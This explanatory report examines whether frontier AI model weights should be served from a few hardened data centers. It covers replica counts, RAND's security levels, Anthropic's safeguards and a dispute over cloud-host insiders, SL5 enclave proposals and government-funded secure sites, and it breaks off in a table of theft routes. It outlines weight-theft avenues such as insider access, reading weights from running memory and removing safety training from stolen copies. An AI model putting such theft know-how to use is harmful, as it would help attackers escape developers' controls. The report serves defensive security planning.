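# Serving frontier AI models from a few high-security data centers

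## What does it mean to serve a frontier model from a few hardened sites?

A frontier AI model matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few other companies sell access to such models over the internet and run them in many data centers. Each data center holds the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the company's knowledge or consent. One proposed remedy is to run the strongest models only from a few hardened sites, meaning data centers built or rebuilt to resist theft by well-resourced attackers, including states.

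The weights are a very large file. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on protecting AI data centers, describes them as "massive matrices". A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, according to RAND (2024), a US research organization whose report *Securing AI Model Weights* supplies much of the field's vocabulary. A developer produces the weights by training the model, which is very expensive. Running the trained model to answer requests is a separate activity called inference or serving.

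### The path of one request

Suppose a user in Lisbon types a question into a chat application. The text, perhaps a few kilobytes, travels over the internet to one of the developer's data centers, where a program called a router assigns it to a group of AI chips that already have the model's weights loaded in memory. A frontier model's weights are too large for one chip's memory, so each chip in the group holds part of them. Each working copy of the model is called a replica.

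The chips work in two phases. In prefill they process the whole prompt in parallel and store the intermediate results in a cache. In decode they generate the answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Every request needs both phases, but operators can give each phase its own chips to improve efficiency. *Calibrate, Then Route* (Tumkur, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) studies routing in this design. In a test that NVIDIA describes in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), seven chips for prefill and four for decode produced 10.3% more output per chip than a setup in which every instance did both jobs. When the user in Lisbon sends a follow-up question, the router may pick chips that still hold the cache from the first question. *ELDR* (2026) describes such routers.

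The finished answer goes back to the user as text. In normal operation, each request moves only a few kilobytes in and out of the building, and the terabytes of weights stay inside. But the weights have to sit in working memory the whole time. Encryption protects a file on a disk, but the chips have to compute on decrypted numbers. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the highest level of protection, therefore calls for tamper protection around chip memory "where data exists unencrypted during computation".

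A site is a single data center or campus, and it may hold thousands of replicas. A developer's inference fleet is all the sites and chips from which it serves its models. Users rarely notice how varied a fleet is until something breaks. InfoQ (2025) reported that a routing error at Anthropic, which was then running Claude on chips from Amazon, NVIDIA and Google, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour of August 31, 2025.

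### Why "few copies" cannot mean few copies

It is tempting to describe the proposal as keeping only a few copies of the weights. Simple arithmetic rules that out. Take a fleet of one million chips in which every replica occupies 72:

1,000,000 chips ÷ 72 chips per replica ≈ 13,900 replicas

Both inputs are illustrative but plausible. In April 2026 Anthropic said it was using over one million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips to train and serve Claude. Some of those chips were training models, so the figure overstates how many were available for serving. The figure of 72 chips per copy is the number in one widely used NVIDIA rack, but real copies often use fewer. *ISER-MoE* (2026) reports experiments that ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large Chinese model, on groups of 8, 16 or 32 chips in such a rack. A fleet of a million chips would hold 31,250 copies at 32 chips each, or 125,000 at 8 chips each. If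 a model were too big for one rack, each copy would need more than 72 chips and the fleet would hold fewer copies.

Splitting prefill from decode again raises the number of copies of the weights, because each group of chips needs its own. One *ISER-MoE* configuration had five groups of 8 chips for prefill and one group of 16 for decode, so it loaded six copies across 56 chips. Together, the chips handled 2,626 requests at a time.

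Serving a model from fewer sites does not reduce the number of copies. SemiAnalysis, a firm that tracks data center construction, expected the largest of Amazon's AI campuses to hold just under a million Trainium2 chips. At 72 chips per copy, that campus would have room for nearly all of the 13,900 copies in the example. If the same chips were spread over fifty sites, each site would hold about 280 copies, and the total would be the same.

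### What a developer could limit

A limit on "copies" could apply to at least four different things, and the costs differ greatly between them.

Replicas load their weights from stored master copies. A developer can reduce the number of master copies fairly easily, since users never access them and a few backups guard against loss. RAND places this kind of consolidation at a low level on its security scale and calls it a prerequisite for many other controls. However, it doesn't reduce the number of loaded copies, and a thief can take the weights from either kind of copy.

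Working replicas answer users' requests, so capping the number of replicas limits how many requests the developer can serve. If the developer in the example kept 100 of its 13,900 replicas, it would lose more than 99% of its capacity. More efficient software might recover some of that capacity, but nowhere near all of it. For a product with many millions of users, such a strict limit would amount to withdrawing it.

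Physical sites are the buildings or campuses, each with its own guards, technicians, network links, deliveries and neighbors. Limiting the number of sites does not, in principle, reduce capacity if the developer can find enough power and chips in a few places. It also lets the developer spend its security budget on a few sites instead of many.

A developer also depends on the companies that own or operate its sites and on the countries where they stand, so even four sites could mean relying on four companies under four governments. A cloud provider brings its own employees and suppliers, and RAND lists vendors with access to information as one route by which an attacker can reach the weights. RAND also warns that weights are considerably harder to protect for organizations in countries whose intelligence services have a history of cyber or physical operations on their own soil.

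Serving frontier models from a few hardened sites mainly limits the number of sites and hosts. Thousands of replicas would still exist, but they would all be kept within those sites. This is possible because weights, though large, are a discrete digital object. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts them with the know-how behind a model, which is spread across code, documents, conversations and researchers' heads and can't be gathered into one building. Hardened sites do little to protect that know-how.

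### What a thief gets

Stealing model weights means copying them, so the owner still has them but can't recall the thief's copy, which can be duplicated at almost no cost. By 2024, RAND had cited leaks of two strong models, one from Meta and one from the French company Mistral, and counted at least one of them as a leading model "irreversibly leaked".

A thief also avoids nearly all of the expense of developing a model. RAND cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against less than half a cent to generate a thousand tokens with a finished model. Those models and prices are old, but the gap between the cost of training a model and the cost of running it is what makes weights worth stealing. To run stolen weights, the thief needs only computing power and the model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into, and RAND notes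 that an attacker might infer the architecture from the weights themselves.

Governments worry more about the loss of control than about the lost investment. A developer that serves its own model can refuse requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. A thief who runs a stolen copy avoids these controls and can also remove the model's safety training, as Thiergart points out. The US telecommunications agency NTIA similarly observed that when developers publish a model's weights openly, it is harder to monitor what people do with the model on their own machines than what they do through a developer's interface. Anthropic's June policy framework (2026) lists unauthorized exfiltration of weights first among its critical safety incidents.

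The size of frontier models gives some protection against thieves, but not much against a state. Nobody can run one on a laptop, and a thief would need a comparable fleet to match a developer's entire service. Misusing a stolen model takes far less hardware. On the figures above, a single rack is enough for a working replica, and 56 chips were enough to handle thousands of requests at once. An intelligence agency that wanted to use a stolen model for expert hacking around the clock could probably get a rack.

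The value of stealing a model's weights declines over time. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If anything like that pace continues, rivals will eventually build a model as good as today's best without stealing anything. Keeping the weights secret therefore lets the developer decide who may use the model and for what, but only for months or years. How much that period is worth depends on how dangerous the model is.

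### RAND's attackers and security levels

Calling a site "secure" means little without specifying the attacker. RAND's 2024 report sorts attacking operations into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind them. It defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the class of attack that a system at each level should stop.

| Attacker class | Typical attacker | Rough scale of one operation | A system at the matching level... |
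|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1: can likely stop them |
| OC2 | Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2: can likely stop most |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates; insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with fewer resources but significant access | SL3: can likely stop them |
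| OC4 | Leading state hacking groups, in standard operations | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus state support | SL4: can likely stop most |
| OC5 | The most capable states, in top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, years, up to $1 billion, plus access built up over decades | SL5: could plausibly claim to stop most |

RAND makes a weaker claim for SL5 than for the lower levels, calling that claim only plausible, and in 2024 it judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5. The experts RAND interviewed agreed closely about the lower levels but hardly at all about the upper ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would suffice against any attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. OC4 operations are not rare, since RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can each mount more than 100 a year.

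The levels describe a whole system, and the building is only one part of it. RAND counts 38 ways to get at a model's weights, from software flaws and bribed employees to tampered equipment and armed break-ins, and stresses that strength against one category does not make up for weakness in another. A developer with a physically fortified data center could still be at SL2 because of a weak password policy.

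Current practice is around the middle of the scale. In May 2025 Thiergart guessed that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3. About eighteen months later, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relayed a *Financial Times* story in which two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below SL3. Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to its internal systems. Yet in its own August 2026 risk report, Anthropic placed sophisticated insiders, and states using chains of previously unknown software flaws, outside the scope of its current safeguards, and added that no frontier developer meets that standard. By either account, today's defenses cannot reliably stop the attackers in the bottom two rows of the table, who are the reason to consider hardened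 sites.

### Protection against service

The public has to be able to reach the model, which makes it hard to secure. RAND observed that commercial use normally requires a model to be available online at all hours, which limits how far anyone can isolate it. RAND also doubted that off-the-shelf methods could defend any internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. Thiergart listed it as an open research question whether inference could continue at SL5 at all. The draft SL5 standard's primary use case is a laboratory close to automating its own AI research, on the reasoning that such a laboratory would get a growing share of its value from using the model internally and less from selling access.

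Most people who now use frontier models are outside those laboratories, and many live far from any site a developer would be likely to harden. The central question for a developer that wants to keep serving them is how much safer the weights would be in a few hardened sites, and how much customers would lose in speed, capacity, reliability, price and access.

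## Where are frontier model weights served from today, and why so widely?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all serve their models from many data centers. None of them publishes a list of the buildings that hold its weights, so outsiders must infer the locations from what the companies sell.

By the end of 2025, customers could buy Claude directly from Anthropic or through the three largest clouds, on Amazon's Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Foundry. Amazon and Google each offered it in many regions, which are clusters of nearby data centers that a cloud provider sells under one name. OpenAI relied on Microsoft at first, and during 2025 it also contracted for computing capacity with Oracle, CoreWeave, Google and Amazon. Google serves Gemini mostly from its own data centers, though in 2025 it also began offering it on machines at customers' own sites.

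### What a region list reveals

A customer's software sends its requests to an address called an endpoint. Cloud providers sell several kinds, which differ in how freely the provider can choose where to process a request.

| Endpoint | Where the provider may process a request | What it implies about the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Global | Any region the provider uses for that model | Nothing about the region where the customer connects |
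| Zone, such as the US or the EU | Any participating region inside the zone | At least one region in the zone holds them |
| Single region | Only the named region | That region very probably holds them, in one or more buildings |

Amazon distinguishes the "source region", which accepts the customer's call, from the "destination region", which runs the model. A company in Milan can call Claude from Amazon's Milan region while chips in another country run the model, so Milan could appear on a list of supported regions without holding any weights. A provider's promise to store a customer's data in a given country also doesn't establish where the weights are, because the provider may process the data elsewhere.

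Region lists can also omit sites that hold the weights, because a developer runs its own applications and internal research partly on capacity that cloud customers can't select.

A model's availability in a cloud region suggests, but does not prove, that its weights are held there. It is safer to conclude that a developer selling regional processing on several continents, through several clouds, must keep its weights in many places under several hosts.

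### Why the weights spread

Developers serve model weights from many hosts mainly because they need more chips and electricity than any one host can provide quickly, so they take capacity wherever it is already available. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's report, Anthropic expects its exposure to attack to grow as new computing capacity comes online across providers with uneven security. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company's security team concluded in April 2026 that exposure was growing faster than defenses, partly because of the pace of new infrastructure.

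Chip types also divide the serving fleet. Amazon's Trainium chips are in Amazon's data centers and Google's TPUs are mostly in Google's, while NVIDIA's chips are nearly everywhere. A developer that wants to use all three has to place working copies of its model in each group of chips.

Resale through cloud providers is another reason weights are served so widely. A bank that already keeps its data, billing and access permissions with Amazon would rather call Claude there than set up a new supplier. The cloud provider earns a share of the sale, and the developer gains a customer. Some customers also require processing in their own country or region, so weights are kept in places the developer might not otherwise choose.

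Amazon, Google and Microsoft all develop their own AI models, so a developer that rents from them stores its most valuable asset in a competitor's data center. This was the subject of a public argument in 2025.

### What Anthropic did in May 2025

Anthropic sorts its safeguards into AI Safety Levels. It designed ASL-3 for models that might significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain or make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company activated ASL-3 as a precaution when it released Claude Opus 4, before determining whether the model needed it.

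ASL-3 has two parts, covering misuse by customers and theft of the weights. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes more than 100 new controls against theft. An employee who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the access then expires. Company devices run only approved programs, and changes to sensitive code need extra review and a cryptographic signature. Anthropic also introduced "preliminary" limits on outbound data, which make copying the weights slow and conspicuous because the files are so large. Security and closely related work occupied 5.2% of its employees, just within the 5–10% its own standard called for.

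The same document covers hosts in a single table entry. Third-party partners "must implement equivalent security controls", including multi-factor authentication, code review by more than one person, role-based access, integrity checks, logical separation, insider threat protections, audit logs, penetration testing and access approval. Anthropic did not explain how it checks that a host complies. The published list also includes no explicit physical measure, such as cameras or tamper detection around the machines, although the company presented the items as examples and may privately require more.

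Anthropic aimed these controls mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. How far the controls covered a cloud provider's staff depended on the wording of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks.

### The dispute over hosts' employees

In November 2025, when Microsoft was about to become Claude's third large cloud host, a critic on an online forum accused Anthropic of breaking that policy.

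- Claude is on sale in a wide range of Amazon and Google regions and would soon be in Microsoft's, so its weights sit in many ordinary data centers belonging to all three.
- A senior executive at one of these companies could give a corporate espionage team almost unlimited physical access to the machines, for example by arranging small changes to access logs or by redirecting a new installation to a different machine.
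- A competent team with that access could read the weights out of a running machine's memory. The critic pointed out that Anthropic had itself published a paper on the hardware protections needed to prevent this, and that most data centers had not adopted them.
- Anthropic had promised protection against corporate espionage teams and had made no exception for those of its hosts.

The critic argued that a written commitment should be honored as written. The critic did not call the arrangement reckless, and estimated a chance of about 6% that any of the three hosts would consider such a theft worth attempting within a year.

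Both sides relied on version 2.2 of the policy, which Anthropic reprinted in its ASL-3 report. It required Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The attackers in scope included "corporate espionage teams" and "internal employees". A footnote to "internal employees" excluded "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders", defining sophisticated insiders as those with persistent access, or the ability to "request time-limited access", to "systems that process model weights". A separate clause required Anthropic to document how its models would meet the standard "even if they are deployed in a third-party partner's environment".

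Anthropic had widened this footnote's exclusion on May 14, 2025, six months before the dispute. Until then, the company had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic (2026) describes the change as a minor revision in the policy's version history.

Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer replied that ASL-3 protections covered every environment where the company deployed its models, including clouds, and that it had made no exceptions. He said he could not discuss particular partnerships. A second Anthropic employee argued that the May 14 change had put the scenario out of scope. This employee also doubted that the hosts had teams for stealing from their partners, or that executives would approve such a theft, at least until AI became far more capable.

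The critic objected that no reader would take "insiders" to include another company's staff. By the critic's estimate, the excluded group would number 2,000 to 3,000 people if it included everyone at the hosts who could reach the machines, while readers of the policy had expected perhaps 50 to 100.

The second employee then said that by sophisticated insiders he had meant only people with *authorized* access to the weights, and he was unsure why the footnote referred to access to "systems". He did not believe that thousands of people at the partners had such authorization. On this reading, a technician at a host who could touch the machines but had no authorization was in scope after all, and the employee's impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against such a person. He did not know all the details of how Anthropic had vetted its partners' controls.

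After that concession, the disagreement shifted from wording to the engineering question of whether someone with physical access to a server, but no permission to read the weights, could extract them. Another participant argued that a well-run cloud prevents this. Amazon designed its Nitro servers so that none of its own staff can log in and read a customer's data, and NCC Group, an outside security firm, had found no gaps in that design. The critic replied that attackers with unlimited time at the hardware have a long record of defeating such protections. Confidential computing, which uses hardware to keep weights encrypted or isolated during use, is meant to prevent such attacks.

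The critic has the better case on the wording. Anthropic based its definition of insiders on the phrase "internal employees". In explaining the May 14 change, the changelog reprinted in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argued that "the relatively small number of employees who might be capable of model theft" did not significantly affect the risk. That reasoning works for a few dozen trusted engineers and much less well for the staff of three cloud companies. Some evidence supports the other side. The footnote defines insiders by what they can access, and a host's technician can access a great deal. Anthropic's list of partner controls also includes protection against insiders at the partner.

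But a poorly worded exclusion does not prove a breach. The critic inferred the hosts' weakness from region lists and general experience of hardware attacks, and had no evidence about the machines that run Claude. Anthropic asserted that its partners' controls were adequate but published nothing that would let an outsider check. It is still unknown how many people at the hosts have authorized access to the weights, whether they include senior executives, and whether the physical protections would stop a determined team with management's support.

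### What developers now require of their hosts

The second employee said he would press for clearer wording in the next version of the policy. Anthropic instead rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped the disputed passages. Version 3.4, in force since July 8, 2026, does not define an insider or set a separate requirement for third-party environments.

Two provisions still affect hosts. Anthropic commits to "maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections, which presumably carries forward the 2025 list of partner controls. Its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, must also review major contracts, including "deployment partnerships", for consistency with it. The review requirement is public, but the contract terms that result from it are not.

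The policy also gives Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry as models become more dangerous. For models that could replace scarce experts in developing new chemical or biological weapons, it recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", the level designed to defend against leading state hacking groups. For models that could automate AI research, it also recommends that even insiders with the highest access, up to the chief executive, should gain no significant ability to cause a catastrophe. Meeting either goal in a rented data center would require far more of the host than the 2025 list does. But Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations unilaterally.

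Anthropic has tightened its own security. During 2026 it cut the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights, set its computing clusters to block outbound traffic by default, and made internal services verify one another's identity before communicating. It also temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Its announcement of these changes also sets out practices for "external partners", but these apply to organizations that test unreleased models with reduced safeguards, not to cloud hosts.

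The August 2026 risk report lists ten controls on weights, a few of which deal directly with location. Anthropic restricts where in cloud storage the weights may be kept and rejects privileged operations from unapproved places. ai.rud.is notes that the public version withholds caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying which six. This secrecy may well be sensible, since a list of weak points would help a thief, but it also keeps the public from knowing whether any of the caveats concern a host.

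The other two developers have also tied security to capability. The 2025 revision of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends a RAND security level for each dangerous capability threshold. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework called for stronger security controls once a model reached the "High" capability threshold. Standards like these bind a cloud provider only through its contract with the developer, and developers keep the security terms largely private. Those terms matter more for OpenAI, which rents much of its computing capacity, than for Google, which owns most of the data centers where Gemini runs.

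## What exactly have security researchers proposed?

Several groups have published rules for where a developer should keep its model weights. Later proposals build on the rules in RAND's 2024 report. In March 2026 a task force with contributors from the leading developers drafted a stricter standard, and in August RAND published a design for data centers that only run models.

These proposals mainly restrict what kind of place may hold weights, and do much less to limit the number of places. The rule closest to such a limit is in the middle of RAND's scale.

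### RAND's rules on copies

Even if a developer protects its main copy of a model very well, attackers can steal the weights from a neglected copy. RAND's rules on copies therefore get stricter at each higher security level.

At SL1, a developer keeps its weights mostly with standard cloud providers and trusts employees not to move sensitive files off company systems. At SL2, weights must stay on servers and can't be kept on laptops. Researchers may still copy them to other servers on the internal network, and the developer doesn't need a complete list of those copies. But every copy must meet the SL2 rules on encryption, access and logging, and the developer must either block copies that break the rules or search for them regularly. An ordinary commercial cloud data center meets RAND's physical requirements for SL2. Some developers still fell short of SL2 in May 2025, when Thiergart said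 researchers sometimes had weights on their laptops.

At SL3, the developer stores weights in "a small number of centrally managed locations". Several people must approve each new full copy, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer. At most 20 people may have the ability to make one.

RAND does not define "small" or make clear what counts as a location. Its examples are separate copies for training, research and production, which are uses rather than buildings. It also mentions setting up a new data center as an ordinary reason to copy the weights. A developer could therefore read SL3 as allowing production weights in dozens of data centers, as long as the right people had approved each one and one team managed them all. A stricter reader would object that dozens is not a small number, but RAND's examples fit the looser reading better. The ambiguity matters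 because the security reviews Faisal describes put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3.

Other SL3 rules restrict the choice of site more clearly. A developer that uses a cloud provider needs a network dedicated to sensitive data, such as Amazon's GovCloud, and machines it shares with no other customer. The developer or a high-end security firm, rather than the building's owner, must guard the site. Anyone walking in from a public area must pass at least two locked doors or staffed checkpoints. Guards must search for intruders frequently, for example every hour, and routinely check for hidden devices. A developer that sells its model through ordinary cloud regions on several continents would probably have to change many of those sites to comply.

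SL4 requires "protected setups" that are physically separate from the outside world. A developer may have several, each with its own copy of the weights. A setup can be a single machine or a whole data center, and the rules apply at whichever boundary the developer chooses. If the developer draws the boundary around a building, it must control every connection out, including the one to its own offices. Hardware at the boundary must cap the total data that leaves, and simple special-purpose chips must handle all requests and answers.

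RAND suspected that standard cloud service could not meet these conditions, although "a more boutique service" might. At a minimum, the developer's machines would need a separate room. RAND also bars third parties from the protected setup altogether, which is difficult when the developer's host owns the building and employs the technicians.

### Why SL5 does not require few sites

RAND proposes two ways to store weights at SL5. One is a completely isolated network. No more than 50 gigabytes may leave it each month by any route, including paper and disks. RAND expected developers to train models and do much of their research on this network.

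The other is a new kind of hardware security module. An ordinary module is a tamper-resistant device that holds a secret key and uses it on request but never releases it. The organizations that vouch for the identity of websites keep their most valuable keys in such devices. RAND's version would hold an AI model's weights. It would accept requests and return answers, but its hardware would have no way to output the weights.

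RAND expected developers to need many of these devices and to use them for all production work, including public access, internal use and installations on customers' own premises. So the highest level of the scale does not itself limit developers to a few sites. If each device can protect the weights inside it, a developer can in principle put devices in many buildings.

Cost would still push a developer toward fewer sites, because RAND requires an SL4-style protected environment around the devices, with several armed guards on duty at all times. The devices are also hypothetical. In 2024 RAND knew of no working example, and it left open basic questions, such as whether one device should be able to copy its weights to another when demand rises.

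RAND drew these rules from interviews with 32 experts, who disagreed about some of the most important ones. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. Some considered outbound limits extremely useful, while others considered them both ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. The experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing is valuable, but this doesn't support having few sites, because a developer could use the technique at many sites as well as at a few.

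### The SL5 Task Force's sealed enclaves

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project that began in March 2025, wants US developers to be able to switch to SL5 within months of deciding to. The Institute for Security and Technology writes in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that, on the current path, SL5 will probably arrive only after AI has started to automate AI research. The task force's draft standard therefore concentrates on what takes longest to prepare, such as buildings and chips. Contributors to the draft include the security chief of OpenAI, the deputy security chief of Anthropic and a former security chief of Google DeepMind, though they do not necessarily endorse all of it.

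Thiergart and colleagues describe two layers of protection. The outer layer, the SL5 Network, has no connection to the internet or any other outside network. It can link several data centers and offices, but traffic between them must pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic. The inner layer consists of weight enclaves, which hold the weights and every system that needs direct access to them. Nobody may write code interactively in an enclave. Programmers test and sign their code elsewhere before it enters the enclave.

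Each enclave must be in a single facility. A developer may have enclaves at several facilities but may not connect them directly by network. Hardware restricts how fast data can leave an enclave, and anything too large to send at that speed, such as a full set of weights, has to travel on encrypted physical media.

Suppose a developer has enclaves in Virginia, Texas and Oregon and finishes training a new model in Texas. Couriers would carry the weights on encrypted drives to Virginia and Oregon, where staff would load them onto the local chips. Delivery would be slow but workable for serving, because replicas at different sites answer requests independently. Training one model across all three sites would be far harder, because the chips would have to exchange large amounts of data throughout. Thiergart and colleagues accept that such training may be infeasible under their rule. They speculate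 that some kinds of training could instead synchronize the sites once a day by physical delivery.

The researchers propose this rule because they do not know whether any long-distance link can withstand attacks by a leading state, even with several encryption devices in a row. They ask for evidence that might change the requirement. If engineers could show that such links were safe, there would be much less reason to keep enclaves off a shared network.

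The draft sets no maximum number of enclaves. It also leaves open whether an enclave needs its own building, its own room or only its own rack, so one campus might contain several.

For a company with paying customers, the ban on outside connections matters more than the number of enclaves. The draft focuses on a developer's internal research and specifies that the SL5 Network contains no publicly accessible components, so the user in Lisbon could not send a question to a model in one of these enclaves. However, the strictest rules cover only the models that a developer designates as needing SL5 protection. A developer could protect its most capable model by keeping it in enclaves for its own researchers, and sell customers only a weaker one from an ordinary fleet.

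### RAND's inference-only data centers

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) is the published design closest to serving models from hardened sites. It proposes purpose-built SL5 facilities for running already trained models. These facilities would protect the weights, the algorithms and the data that users send in against theft and tampering.

RAND proposes dividing each facility into strictly separate parts and using data diodes, devices that physically let data flow in only one direction. A request could enter through one diode and the answer could leave through another. Engineers would formally verify the rules for moving information between the parts, meaning they would prove mathematically that the rules work as specified. Designers would include only the features the facility needs, from the overall concept down to the circuits.

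RAND believes such a facility can be built today with proven technologies, although in 2024 it judged SL5 unattainable. Much of the difference is due to the new facility's narrower job. It only runs finished models, under severe restrictions, while RAND's earlier benchmark had to accommodate training, research and public access. RAND recommends detailed design and prototyping as the next steps, so its confidence is based on the components rather than on experience with a complete site.

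The design's restrictions include fixed software and limits on connectivity and physical access. RAND acknowledges that these make it unsuitable for general use, and recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026), a talk from earlier in the year, helps explain why anyone would accept such restrictions. Comer, who works at RAND, and Young, a consultant, described how they had planned an AI data center that could withstand a nation-state attacker. They used a method from safety engineering that starts with the losses a system must prevent and derives design constraints from them. They listed the steps in running a generic data center, removed as many steps and features as they could, and then worked out how to control the rest.

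The result was a data center quite unlike a commercial one:

- Users must tolerate delayed answers and periods without service.
- The software is fixed and there is no networking. An attacker can't hide malicious code in a routine update, but the operator can't quickly repair a fault either.
- Engineers design the equipment for this one purpose instead of buying general-purpose systems.
- Few physical goods enter the site, which leaves fewer chances to smuggle in tampered parts.
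- Very few people work there, so an intelligence service has fewer people to bribe or threaten.

Such a site could serve an analyst who submits a batch of documents in the evening and collects the results the next morning, but not a chat application or coding tool whose users expect a reply in seconds. RAND's August design seems slightly less strict, since it allows limited connectivity where the talk ruled out networking.

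Comer and Young also concluded that adding security controls to a general-purpose data center has "limited upside". If they are right, a developer can't reach SL5 by gradually improving the sites it already rents. But they based this conclusion on a design exercise with experts and did not test a hardened commercial site against a purpose-built one.

According to a report covered in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, neither existing data centers nor the AI laboratories could stop a state from stealing model weights. Some protections are hard to add later, so IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* concentrates on the decisions companies make when they plan, build and operate a data center. It proposes that the US Commerce Department map the supply chains behind these sites and discourage the use of Chinese components.

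### Government sites and special zones

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 report, proposes that the US government pay for the most secure sites. Federal agencies would first study whether they could convert existing facilities. The Defense or Energy Department would then support small pilot sites that run models but do not carry out the main phase of training. The pilots would test equipment, train staff and handle sensitive work for government clients.

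They would also serve as "emergency" sites for models that turn out, after training, to need much stronger protection. A developer might discover a dangerous capability within days of finishing a model, but a hardened site takes years to build. If no such site already existed, the developer would have to leave the weights where they were or take the model out of use.

Nevo proposes that after the pilots, the government and industry build full-scale SL5 data centers for tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them, and public-private partnerships would run them, much as contractors run the Energy Department's national laboratories. Nevo doubts that companies would do this alone. A company bears only part of the harm from a stolen or sabotaged model, and if it spends heavily on security while its rivals do not, it falls behind.

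*Establishing Special Compute Zones* proposes a trade to overcome the same competitive problem. The US government would set aside regions where companies could quickly build AI clusters of at least five gigawatts, and would help with permits, supplies and power plant financing. In return, companies would accept security requirements strong enough to resist nation-states. The zones would concentrate a lot of computing power in particular regions, but the proposal aims to build quickly and securely, not to reduce the number of sites.

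Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) focuses mainly on which assets and workloads a company may place in which countries, and under what conditions. A policy based on this approach might allow ten sites in closely allied countries and none elsewhere. It might also let a country host a weaker model but not the strongest one.

The US government has started writing its own guidance. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a draft from the federal standards agency, examines threats to AI data centers and gaps in their defenses, and makes basic recommendations. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, connects the draft to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which called for technical standards for high-security AI data centers.

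### Why there is no agreed number

No prominent figure appears to have argued in print for or against a fixed maximum number of sites, such as five per developer. RAND's 2024 report and the draft SL5 standard both set conditions for each site and let the developer decide how many it can afford.

This is a sensible approach, because the number of sites a developer has is a poor measure of how well it protects them. A cap of five, for example, would allow three neglected sites but prohibit eight sites at SL4. A cap might still be useful in a law or treaty, because an inspector can count buildings much more easily than judge whether each one could resist an intelligence agency.

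Strict conditions also tend to reduce the number of sites without a cap. The draft SL5 standard requires two people with its highest internal clearance to be present at all times in the areas that house protected systems. If a site has one such area and staffs it around the clock:

2 people × 168 hours a week ÷ 40 hours per employee = 8.4 full-time employees

Four sites would need about 34 of these employees and fifty would need 420, before allowing for holidays, illness, guards or repair work. The developer would have to interview each employee, check their references and monitor them intensively. Few developers would choose to do that at fifty sites if four could provide the same capacity.

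The proposals differ in the attackers they address and in whom they would let use the models.

| Proposal | Main attackers | Where weights may be | Intended users |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, SL2 | Professional opportunists | The developer's servers, including standard clouds; all copies must meet the rules | Public and internal |
| RAND, SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | A "small number" of centrally managed locations, on dedicated machines | Public and internal |
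| RAND, SL4 | Leading state hacking groups in standard operations | One or more isolated setups; standard clouds probably do not qualify | Public and internal, through restricted interfaces |
| RAND, SL5 | The most capable states in top-priority operations | An isolated network, or many tamper-proof devices in protected environments | Researchers on the isolated network; public, internal and on-premises users through the devices |
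| Thiergart and colleagues | The most capable states in top-priority operations | Any number of enclaves, each in one facility, with no direct network links between them | The developer's own researchers and AI systems |
| RAND, inference data centers | The most capable states | Purpose-built SL5 facilities | National security, emergency response and pilot projects |
| Nevo | The most capable states | Small pilot sites, then large government-owned data centers | Government clients at first; also models that need emergency protection |
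| *Establishing Special Compute Zones* | Nation-states | US regions with clusters of at least five gigawatts | AI and computing companies |

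## Do fewer sites make theft less likely?

Each additional site gives a thief another building to break into, more technicians to bribe and often another landlord to exploit, so closing sites should make theft less likely. But many attacks on model weights target the company or its software rather than a particular site, so the benefit depends on how much of a developer's risk comes from each kind of attack. Nobody appears to have published a measurement of either.

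### Which attacks depend on the number of sites?

RAND groups its 38 ways to steal model weights into nine categories. The categories do not separate attacks that multiply with the number of sites from those that do not, and most contain both kinds.

| RAND's category | Risks that grow with the number of sites | Risks that stay about the same |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code | Machines at one site that miss an update | Flaws in software that every site runs |
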